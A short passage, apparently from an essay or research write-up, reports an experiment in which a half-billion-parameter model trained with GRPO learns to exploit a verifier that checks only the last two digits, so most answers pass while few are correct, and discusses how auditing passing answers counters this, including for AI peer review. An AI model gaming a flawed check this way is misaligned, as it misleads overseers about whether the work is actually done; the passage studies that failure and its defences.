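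In one test, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every passing answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

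Those results come from a task with one obvious shortcut, so a few audits were enough to identify it. Egashira and colleagues had less success when they simply used a correct verifier on some of the steps. When they used it on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. Undeserved credit in peer review would take many forms, and each audit would require an expert to read both the manuscript and the review. Planting errors in manuscripts would reduce this work only for the planted flaws.
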